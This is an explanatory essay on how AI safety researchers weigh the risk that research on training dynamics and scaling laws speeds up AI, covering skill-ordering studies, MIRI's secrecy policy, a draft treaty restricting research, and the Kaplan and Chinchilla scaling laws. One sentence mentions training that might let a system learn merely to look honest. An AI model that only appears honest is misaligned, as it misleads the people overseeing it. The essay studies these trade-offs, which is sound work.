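# How AI safety researchers weigh the risk that their work on training and scaling speeds up AI

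## What training research is and why it can help both safety and capabilities

Some researchers who want to lower the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) study how AI systems learn and how much the systems improve when developers make them bigger. Their results can help people test AI and keep control of it, but they can also help companies build more powerful AI for less money, and therefore sooner. Researchers, their funders and their critics have argued for years about how to weigh these effects.

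### Training, loss and compute

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions that turn an input, such as the first half of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers set by training rather than by hand. A large model has many billions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts wrote at the request of governments, explains that during training, developers show the network a great many examples, and an algorithm adjusts the network when it makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

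The algorithm needs a number that measures how bad the mistakes are, and that number is the loss. For a language model it is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. A model that gave the right word an even chance scores about 0.7 on that word, and one that gave it a chance of one in a hundred scores about 4.6, so lower is better. At each step the algorithm works out how the loss would respond to a small change in every parameter, then moves all of them a little way downhill:

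$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its slope and $\eta$ for the size of the step.

Large models need an enormous number of such calculations. "Compute" refers to both the computing power that does them and the amount of calculation. The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the cost of compute for one leading model at about $500 million, and cited projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the compute used for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

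Research on training dynamics examines how a network's behaviour and internal structure change during training, including which skills come first, whether they appear gradually or all at once, and what in the data produces them. Research on scaling examines how results change as models, training data and compute grow. Its main result is the scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss, or average error across everything it tries to predict, from its size, training data or compute. Because the loss is an average, it can fall smoothly for weeks while particular skills appear abruptly, and it doesn't show which skills those are.

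People who do this research often have several reasons for it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, hope that a theory of learning will improve performance for a fixed budget of compute and data, and make training faster. They also hope the same theory will make AI safer, because governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and because the theory could support efforts to understand the inner workings of networks.

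### One finding, two uses

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study of the order in which models acquire skills, shows how closely the benefits to safety and capabilities can be linked. The team wrote 91 small tests. Some were simple, such as copying a word or turning "run" into "running". Others combined simple steps, such as making that change and then putting the result in capitals. The team gave the tests to copies of ten openly available models that the developers had saved at intervals during training, and noted when each model first passed a fixed level of accuracy on each test.

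The models learned skills in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 across all 45 pairs of models (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation). In 54 of 76 cases, a combined skill appeared no earlier than its parts, but in the other 22 it appeared before at least one of them. The team could also predict a combined skill's learning curve without testing for that skill during training, by comparing the model's internal activity on that skill's task with its activity on other tasks.

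This research could help safety testers by giving them early warning of new skills. If one skill usually follows another, a tester can start looking for the second as soon as the first appears, months before the developer releases the finished model. Liu and colleagues propose this kind of monitoring, but their tests cover skills such as translation and simple logic, so early warning of dangerous skills is still some way off.

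An engineer who wants a stronger model can use the same list. When a model stalls on mathematics problems, its overall score does not show whether it lacks arithmetic, planning or reading comprehension, but a map of prerequisites might. Liu and colleagues add that the map could guide decisions about which data to train on. The work was partly funded as safety research, through a technical AI safety grant that one of the seven researchers had from Coefficient Giving, a large funder known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

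Once researchers know what a skill depends on, they can try to make it appear earlier in training. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* with induction heads, small parts of a network that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of B. The team estimated how much each training sample had helped induction heads form in four small models, then retrained the models. The heads formed late or weakly when the team blocked learning from the most influential samples, at most a tenth of the total, and early when it repeated those samples. Doing the same with random samples had no such effect. Many of the influential samples were repetitive material such as computer markup, and artificial data with the same patterns also made the heads form early.

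Wang and Murfet (2026) report in *Patterning* that they could also speed up, delay or prevent the formation of the same structure in a model of 3 million parameters, by changing how much weight training gave to particular words. Both work at Timaeus, a research group that studies learning for the sake of AI safety, and their tools come from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning for models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. They aim to choose data that make a network generalise as its developers intend. In another experiment, they trained networks on a bracket-sorting task that two different algorithms could solve perfectly on the training data, and by adjusting the data they shifted how many networks settled on each algorithm. This kind of control would help developers train a system that might learn either to be honest or merely to look honest,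 and it can also make a model learn a wanted skill sooner.

In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, models trained with extra helpful samples ended up at about the same level as models trained without them, but got there faster. Faster training costs less. *PRECOCIAL* (2026), a paper on generating training data automatically, cites a result in which a one-billion-parameter model trained first on artificial formal languages reached its usual final loss with 33% fewer tokens (words or pieces of words). A developer who needs a third less data can use the savings to train a larger model.

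Chance limits how much training research can help both safety testers and engineers. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten training runs at each of five model sizes, with different random starting parameters. Certain skills appeared abruptly, at times that varied by chance. The skills could still appear in a stable order, but neither a tester nor an engineer can count on one appearing at a particular point in training.

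### The terms of the argument

Research is dual use when it can serve both safety and the building of more capable AI. People worry about capabilities externalities, which are side effects of safety research that make AI systems more capable or cheaper to build. The term comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), in which Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that a researcher can raise a safety score either by improving safety alone or by improving the model in general. Truthfulness is one of their examples, because training a model to be more truthful can predictably make it more capable.

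Such externalities do occur. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concerns Hungry Hungry Hippos, a language-model design whose inventors drew on earlier research into induction heads. The case study's author doubted that the design would bring powerful AI much closer, but began to take the downsides of publishing such research more seriously. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on Stanford University's website, goes further and praises the research, saying that sustained study of attention, the mechanism by which a network picks out the relevant parts of its input, has led to "numerous fundamental improvements".

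An externality does damage only if it changes when things happen. Counterfactual speed-up is how much earlier something happened than it would have without a given person's or group's work. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, one of the two Timaeus researchers, told Filan about a benign example from his earlier career in pure mathematics. Without him, a theorem might not have been proved for decades, so he was "moving that moment forward in time". He thought this was a good use of a life, but in AI this kind of speed-up may be what researchers need to avoid.

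The usual answer to this problem is differential progress, which means speeding up protective work relative to dangerous work. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called his version differential technological development. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress* entry, Bostrom offered it as an alternative to slowing all technology, arguing that people should treat technologies differently because some raise risk and others lower it. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the idea from technologies to knowledge. According to LessWrong's *Differential intellectual progress* entry, they argued that work on AI safety should outpace work on AI capability so that the first superhuman AI is safe.

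*Differential technological development*, an introduction to Bostrom's concept, raises the objection that any feasible technology will eventually be built. Even if that is true, the order in which technologies arrive can still change, and a safeguard that arrives a year before the danger is worth far more than one that arrives a year after. The harder problem for training research is that Bostrom's advice assumes protective work can be separated from dangerous work, and a result like the ordering of skills belongs to both categories.

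### Four quantities

Disputes over training results that help both safety and capabilities are about how much a result helps each, how soon others would have found it, and how harmful it is for powerful AI to arrive earlier.

The help to capabilities is the easiest to estimate. For a model of fixed size, the compute needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the 33% saving in tokens is like having 1.5 times as much compute. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for computing power adjusted for better methods. If actual compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a factor of 1.5 corresponds to about three months of growth. This figure is crude and probably too high, because the result comes from a small model and a leading developer may already have methods that give the same gain.

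The speed-up would be three months only if nobody else had been close to the same result, which is often doubtful in training research. In January 2026, Chen and colleagues published a paper showing how to speed up or hold back the development of induction heads by changing the data. Wang and Murfet, working in a different country and using different mathematics, published a paper that month showing how to do the same. Four months earlier, *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) had described "a growing line of work" on making models able to learn from examples in their input earlier in training.

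A training trick speeds up AI less if someone else would soon have found it. Suppose a trick is worth three months of progress, but a rival would have published it one month later. Then no milestone arrives more than one month early. After that month, the world is back on the path it would have followed anyway, so a dangerous system years away arrives on the same date in either case. The exception is a result that sets off something further in the meantime, such as new research or a wave of investment. The early start can then grow instead of fading, and the size of the original trick is a poor guide to the size of the speed-up.

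Write $\Delta t$ for the speed-up in months, $h$ for the harm that each month of earlier arrival does, and $S$ for the safety that the result buys, in the same units as the harm. The work is worth doing and publishing if

$$S > h \, \Delta t$$

People can at least argue about $\Delta t$ with evidence, from token counts and publication dates. They rarely have measurements of $h$ or $S$.

The harm $h$ is hard to estimate because it has not happened yet, and nobody can observe what an extra month would have changed. Its size depends on how people would use the time. Losing a month would do a lot of harm if safety researchers would have used it to finish a safeguard, but little if they would have spent it waiting for better models to study. The baseline pace of progress is also unclear. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will stall, continue at its recent pace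 or accelerate dramatically.

The many safety benchmarks measure $S$ less well than one would hope. *Safetywashing* (2024) finds that scores on many of them rise with general capability, so a bigger model does better even without any safety work, and a company can present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety. The benefit of basic research also usually depends on what other people later build with it. For example, a map of when skills emerge protects people only if a developer uses it to guide testing and acts on the results.

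*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends that safety researchers report their work's effect on general capabilities alongside its effect on safety, and try to improve the ratio. This would help with methods that researchers can apply to a model and score, but less with theory. Murfet told Filan that he had thought about the question carefully and was still "very uncertain as to how to compute on these trade-offs". He said that a theory may explain almost nothing for a long time and then suddenly explain a great deal, so his judgement could look foolish within six months.

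### Who counts as a safety-motivated researcher

A safety-motivated researcher here means someone who gives reducing catastrophic risk from AI as the reason for their work. Murfet qualifies because he told Filan that applications to alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) now motivate most of his research. The term includes people at companies that build leading models and at small nonprofits, whether or not their critics find the reason convincing.

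The label "safety research" describes the motive for the work rather than its effect. *Safetywashing* observes that people often treat research as relevant to safety just because a safety team or a famous safety researcher released it. The work on induction heads is a good reason not to do this. Wang and Murfet belong to a group that exists to make AI safer, while Chen and colleagues say they aim for scientific understanding and finer control over models. An engineer could learn from either paper how to make induction heads form sooner.

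## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's policy of withholding research

A researcher who can't tell whether a result will do more for safety or for capabilities can keep it private. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made this its normal practice in 2018. MIRI says it began working on alignment in about 2003.

### The 2018 rule

Nate Soares, who led the institute, announced the policy in MIRI's *2018 Update*. Most research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning staff would keep results inside the institute unless they explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

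The policy mattered most for a research programme MIRI had begun in 2017. MIRI's staff thought that powerful systems trained by gradient descent would be too opaque to align. They wanted an equally general method whose workings people could follow, and they wrote software to test their ideas. Soares gave no technical details. MIRI still published some theory, including a new mathematical description of agents and their surroundings, but it warned in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that such public work was "unrepresentative" of its research as a whole.

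Soares argued that a good theory of alignment might also show people how to build stronger AI, that nobody can reliably predict which insights will have that effect, and that half-finished ideas are of little use to outsiders. He concluded that publishing might do harm and that MIRI would lose little by waiting.

Soares illustrated the uncertainty with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic, which computes an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, shows how large a rounding error could be but doesn't make any calculation faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't identify pictures of cats by itself, yet it was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Soares thought it plausible that MIRI's results would resemble either one.

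He also thought secrecy would help people think. He and his colleagues had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might help capabilities, because they hadn't yet worked out the consequences. Researchers said they considered a wider range of ideas at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Under the new policy, they could talk freely inside MIRI and consider the dangers before any wider release. The evidence for this benefit was the researchers' own impressions.

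The premises are less consistent than they seem. An idea too raw to help an alignment researcher is probably too raw to help an engineer, so publishing it does little immediate harm. The danger is that others might build on it, perhaps five or ten years later. But someone else may find the same idea by then, as Soares acknowledged when he listed the drawbacks of delay. He also granted that the danger mattered less if the deep learning of 2018 was already close to human-level AI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence capabilities work.

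### What followed

Soares expected the policy to have "substantial" drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, it would get less scientific feedback, and donors would struggle to judge whether its work deserved support. Researchers elsewhere would miss insights they could have used. He still predicted that the policy would speed up MIRI's research overall.

MIRI seems to have been able to keep hiring and raising money under the policy. In a fundraising appeal at the end of 2019, it reported that its research team had doubled in two years, although part of that growth came before it announced the policy. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, about two thirds of the support it reported for the year. Unlike small donors, who have only the published work to go on, a large funder can ask for a private briefing.

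In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left in the project to keep it as their main focus, and some staff were leaving. One reason was that the work was moving too slowly. Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory.

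Secrecy made this failure harder to learn from. Outside readers might have found a flaw in the theory, or shown that the theory was sound and the execution poor. Another group could now spend years on the same approach without knowing where it went wrong. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since ambitious basic research often fails and MIRI had called the project "blue sky" from the start. But if secrecy sped up the work, the gain was too small for the project to succeed.

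The benefit is just as hard to assess, because nobody outside MIRI can say whether it held back anything that would have helped capabilities. In the inequality above, withholding a result brings the speed-up $\Delta t$ close to zero but also removes most of the safety benefit $S$ that would have come from other people using it.

### The 2023 debate about interpretability

In 2023 safety researchers argued about whether to publish interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained networks. This work is much closer to commercial AI than MIRI's project was. The Hungry Hungry Hippos language model helped prompt the debate. According to a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, people in AI safety saw the model as a capabilities advance that had come out of interpretability.

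Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, reasoned that a better understanding of modern AI could help people improve it. He guessed that interpretability researchers were not yet close to insights that would improve it significantly. But he thought that if they ever learned enough to make a real difference to safety, they would come across serious capability improvements on the way. He concluded that researchers should keep their work private once it could significantly advance the leading models. He wanted them to share it within a cross-organisation network whose members would promise not to use it to build stronger AI.

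Soares's rule is looser than MIRI's, because it allows open publication until the work becomes dangerous. Researchers therefore have to notice when that happens, and Soares had argued in 2018 that such predictions are very difficult. One participant in the debate expected that people would often find out whether an insight was dangerous only years after publication, once the field had worked out everything it could do. If that is right, researchers who follow the rule will either stop publishing too late or stop so early that they slow the growth Soares wanted for the field.

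The commenter 1a3orn objected that Soares was treating interpretability as a search for one big insight. If it is more like building software, it improves through thousands of small changes by people who use it, and secrecy would prevent most of those changes. 1a3orn would rather have capabilities six months further ahead after five years, with everyone able to look inside their models fairly easily, than have neither the tools nor the speed-up. This gives a figure for the speed-up, but the figure is a guess, and the argument also depends on developers using the tools to catch dangerous behaviour as well as to improve performance.

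Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, took a position between general secrecy and general openness. They reasoned that alignment is probably hard enough to need many people building on each other's work, which publication makes possible. Publication also brings in newcomers and exposes mistakes. But most machine-learning researchers who read a widely circulated paper will care more about capabilities than alignment, and publication can't be undone. Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that authors should first show work with high capabilities potential to a few trusted people, and publish work with low capabilities potential widely.

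In practice, researchers choose between sharing a result in a private document, on a specialist forum, as a public preprint or in a conference paper. Hobbhahn and Chan considered a basic insight into how networks work riskier than a technique for detecting what a network represents, and they saw very little risk in finding one more example of a known mechanism. They also warned that a few publications probably account for most of the good and the harm, so an author who has safely published five minor results has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

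Their rule works only if some results help alignment much more than capabilities, but they thought the two kinds of usefulness probably rise together. If the two rise in strict proportion, comparing them gives the same result for every paper. One commenter made a similar point, saying that it is "all one tech tree" because people who understood a network well enough to align it would have learned most of what they needed to make it stronger. The rule is more useful for work that clearly helps one much more than the other, such as a method that makes a model easier to inspect but slightly worse at its task.

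Another commenter defended publication on the grounds that far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capabilities, so a useful paper would add a lot to the small field and almost nothing to the large one. But if the same paper helps both fields, the imbalance also means that far more people could use it for capabilities. The argument holds only if interpretability results are usually of little use to engineers.

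The record up to 2023 gave that view some support. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two recent capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that research on induction heads had been a core motivation, and they thought that work on the insides of particular networks had otherwise produced very few gains. The 2026 experiments on induction heads by Chen and colleagues support Soares's premise that understanding a mechanism can help people speed up training, but they don't show the large jump in capabilities that he feared. His prediction was about a more successful field, so a few modest cases can't confirm or refute it.

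Some participants questioned the focus on publishing. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan asked for an opinion, thought the choice of project mattered more, because research that would do direct harm if published is usually not worth doing. A commenter with students at the University of Melbourne pointed out that academics will publish something in any case, so moving them from ordinary capabilities work to dual-use interpretability may be an improvement even if some of their papers help engineers.

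### From withholding results to banning research

In January 2024, MIRI changed its strategy, making public communication and policy its top priority, ahead of research. MIRI said in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) for a very long time. It said its aim was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide.

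An institute that withholds its own results can't stop others from making progress, and neither can a country that pauses alone. Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, who all worked at MIRI, estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They drafted a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until it is safe to do so.

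The draft would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. It would also restrict research on algorithms and training methods. The argument is that if governments limit only compute, better algorithms will keep making AI more capable.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{24}$ operations today will take only $10^{22}$ after $t$ years, where

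$$3^t = \frac{10^{24}}{10^{22}} = 100, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2$$

The draft would let people keep up to 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, outside monitored facilities. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares this to the computing cluster of a well-funded university lab. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster needs about two years to perform $10^{24}$ operations and a week to perform $10^{22}$. After four years of unrestricted research, its owner could spend a week training, without permission, a model as capable as the best one that inspectors could have approved at the start. MIRI suggested in December 2025 that the compute needed to match existing capabilities might be falling as much as 60-fold a year. At that rate, the owner could do this after little more than one year of research.

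The premise that a limit on compute would not be enough has support outside MIRI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also expects better data and algorithms to keep improving AI under such a limit. The four-year figure may be too short, however, because a limit on compute could also slow algorithmic progress. Past improvements came while compute was growing quickly, and Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites evidence that several of the most important ones bring different benefits at small and large scales.

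### What the draft would restrict

Article VIII of the draft defines restricted research as work that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This includes better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities or dramatically cut the compute required. It also covers research on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips and how to make them. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

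An international technical body would sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must ban. It could change the categories later, but the governing council could veto the changes. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research.

It is unclear how much of the training research in this debate Article VIII would ban. Few people would call it dramatic if a method saved a third of the training data, but in their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues extend the ban to any work that could lower the cost of training, which would include that method. The ban might also include Wang and Murfet's experiments on steering what a network learns, even though they did them for the sake of safety. The article has no separate exemption for safety research.

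Checking compliance would be difficult as well. Scher's 2026 paper describes 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors, automated review of code, and official review of papers before publication. It leaves open which research governments should ban. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the innovations in two leading models, and considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. Testing ideas at full scale takes far more chips and would be easier to detect. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier AI research to 1% to 10% of its earlier level, mainly because most people obey the law, but calls the figure speculative.

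Scher also warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. In the United States, a ban on publication might conflict with the First Amendment. The closest precedent is the nuclear secrecy law, which makes information about weapons design secret from the moment someone produces it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from printing details of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on the law.

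Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty. If governments did adopt one, its limits on research could make it harder to end. Scher and colleagues suggest years of success in alignment research as one condition for lifting the restrictions. Finke also discusses using progress in alignment and interpretability to decide when to relax a limit on AI. If that progress depends on understanding how networks learn, the technical body would have to allow some research that can also make training cheaper.

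## What the 2020 scaling-laws paper found and what it was used for

In January 2020, while MIRI was keeping most of its research private, ten researchers at OpenAI published a result that AI developers could obviously use. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted scaling laws for the size, training data and compute of language models, and advised on how to divide a fixed budget between a bigger model and more data.

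Four of the paper's ten authors, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 with three other people. Anthropic builds leading AI models and gives safety as its reason. Kaplan and McCandlish had led the 2020 research, and Amodei had guided it. A fifth author, Tom Henighan, joined Anthropic's staff. Two of the other founders, Jack Clark and Chris Olah, appear in the paper's acknowledgements.

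### The experiments and the formulas

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind almost all of today's language models, on about 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding the embeddings, the parameters that turn each token into numbers for the rest of the network. The researchers left these out because the trend looked cleaner without them. A typical run took 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, enough to go through the whole collection almost six times.

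The team then separated the effects of model size, data and compute. To measure the effect of size, they trained every model on all the text until the loss had nearly stopped falling. To measure the effect of data, they trained one large model on smaller and smaller portions of the text, down to 22 million tokens, and stopped each run when the loss on unseen text no longer improved. For compute, they compared the runs to find the model size that gave the lowest loss for each amount of compute, and corrected for the number of tokens processed per step.

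In each case the results fell close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, which means that the loss follows a power law:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1 \times 10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of tokens and $C$ the compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit of about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations. Each formula applies only when nothing else limits the model's performance. The large constants depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning, but the exponents show how much the loss falls as each quantity grows. With an exponent of 0.050, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.050} \approx 0.89$, a drop of about 11%.

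| What grows | Exponent | Loss after doubling | Loss after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% lower | 16% lower |
| Data | 0.095 | 6% lower | 20% lower |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3% lower | 11% lower |

Suppose a model starts with a loss of 3.0, so it typically gives the right token a probability of about 5%. Ten times the compute lowers the loss to 2.67 and raises the probability to about 7%. A developer needs a million times the original compute to halve the loss and raise the probability to 22%.

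The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. At a fixed number of parameters, the team could change the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with little effect on the loss. So a developer with money to spend could expect a larger improvement from building a bigger network than from adjusting its proportions.

### What others had already found

Researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu had published similar curves just over two years earlier, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017). They tested translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, using about 50 years of processor time, and found that error in all four fell as a power of the amount of training data. Their exponents for language models were between 0.06 and 0.09, close to the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues later found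 for data. They also found that a better network design lowered error at every data size without increasing the exponent, and they recommended using such curves to decide how much data and computing power to buy.

Hestness and colleagues cite even earlier signs in a 2001 study of word choice, whose results seemed to follow a power law, and in a 2016 speech-recognition paper whose first author was Dario Amodei. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that another group had very recently fitted a similar formula for data and model size together.

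The 2020 paper extended the pattern to transformers and to larger models. Its main addition was to treat compute as a separate quantity. Hestness and colleagues could tell a developer which model size best suited a given amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues tried to find the best combination of model size and data for a given compute budget, which is closer to the decision a company faces when it has a fixed number of chips for a fixed number of months.

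### Why such a small gain was worth paying for

Ten times the compute reduces the loss by only about 11%. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) notes, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. The essay attributes the enthusiasm for scaling, despite this seemingly terrible return, to how much room there was to spend more. A big company could still afford an experiment thousands of times larger than any before it, and the possible benefits, such as doing much of the work that people now do, were enormous. Income might also rise much faster than accuracy.

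Users can also notice a bigger improvement than the drop in loss suggests. According to Forethought, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. By the 2020 formula, that increase lowers the loss by only 19%, yet people could easily see the difference between generations.

Predictability also lowered the financial risk of training large models. A company can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it wants to predict the result beforehand. With a scaling law, it can train a series of cheap small models and extrapolate from their results to an expensive one. The alternative was to look for better network designs, which Hestness and colleagues said often depended on "unreliable epiphany".

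However, the formulas predict only the loss. Kaplan and colleagues said researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks.

### The advice on size and data

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes $C \approx 6ND$ operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can enlarge the model only by training it on less data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as $C^{0.73}$, so the amount of data should grow as $C^{0.27}$. They advised training very large models and stopping well before the loss levelled off.

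This seems inconsistent with the table above, where data has the larger exponent, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their approach reached the same loss with 65% less compute than the usual practice of training a smaller model almost to its limit. If that was right, any reader could get the results of nearly three times as much compute from the compute they already had.

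"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also points out that its formulas eventually contradict each other. It recommends increasing training data so slowly as compute grows that, at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, the predicted loss falls below the minimum its formulas allow for that much data. It concludes that the laws must fail by about that point, though the estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten.

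### GPT-3

OpenAI put the idea into practice within months. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens with $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. According to the paper's list of contributions, Kaplan and McCandlish predicted that a giant language model would keep improving, and used scaling laws to guide the choice of model size and data. Amodei designed and led the research.

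Brown and colleagues wrote that the scaling-laws analysis led them to train "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". For example, a smaller version of GPT-3, with 2.7 billion parameters, used about as much compute as RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters. The GPT-3 version processed only 300 billion tokens, compared with RoBERTa-Large's 2 trillion.

OpenAI didn't follow the formula exactly when it chose GPT-3's size. For the compute used to train GPT-3, the constants in the 2020 paper give a best size of roughly 500 billion parameters, almost three times the size OpenAI chose.

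The GPT-3 team trained models of eight sizes, from 125 million parameters up, partly to test the power law. It held for another hundredfold increase in compute with only small deviations, even though GPT-3's compute came within a factor of three of the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected the law to break down. Many useful abilities improved as the loss fell. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86% after seeing a few examples, compared with a previous best of 68%. It still did poorly on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

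### The 2022 correction

Several companies then built models with even more parameters and about the same amount of data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that this was a mistake and that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. The team, at Google's AI company DeepMind, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and estimated in three ways how the best model size grows with computing power. The exponents were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, where 0.5 means that model size and data grow equally.

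The difference between exponents of 0.73 and 0.5 matters more as compute budgets grow. With 100 times the compute, a developer following the 2020 advice would use about 29 times the parameters ($100^{0.73}$) and 3.5 times the data, while one following the 2022 advice would use 10 times as much of each.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this against Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%, and needed less compute to run. This was only one comparison at large scale, but the difference was big and in the direction they had predicted.

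They suspected that the earlier error came partly from the step size, which developers usually reduce over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule, lasting about 130 billion tokens, for most runs. Partway through such a run the steps are still large, so the loss is higher than it would be after the same number of tokens in a run planned to end there.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that the schedule made little difference in their own small experiments. They attributed most of the error to leaving out embeddings, which make up a large share of the parameters in the small models studied. When they trained five tiny models, they got an exponent of 0.49 counting every parameter and 0.74 leaving out the embeddings.

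The 2022 paper also changed the formula itself:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The 2020 power laws have no such floor, so they would eventually reach zero. Hoffmann and colleagues also made small errors in fitting the constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) re-analyzed their data and corrected these errors. The corrected exponent for model size is 0.51, so their main advice stands.

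### How much the first paper helped its readers

The corrected constants imply that a model of about 40 billion parameters, trained on about 780 billion tokens, could have matched GPT-3's loss with roughly 40% less compute. This estimate of the compute wasted by following the 2020 advice is rough, because DeepMind used different text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better methods halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, avoiding the waste would have saved as much compute as around six months of better methods.

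*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger estimate, calculating that moving from the 2020 advice to the 2022 advice was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase in compute at the scale typical of notable models in 2023. But this assumes that developers had followed the 2020 formula exactly, and OpenAI, at least, did not do so with GPT-3.

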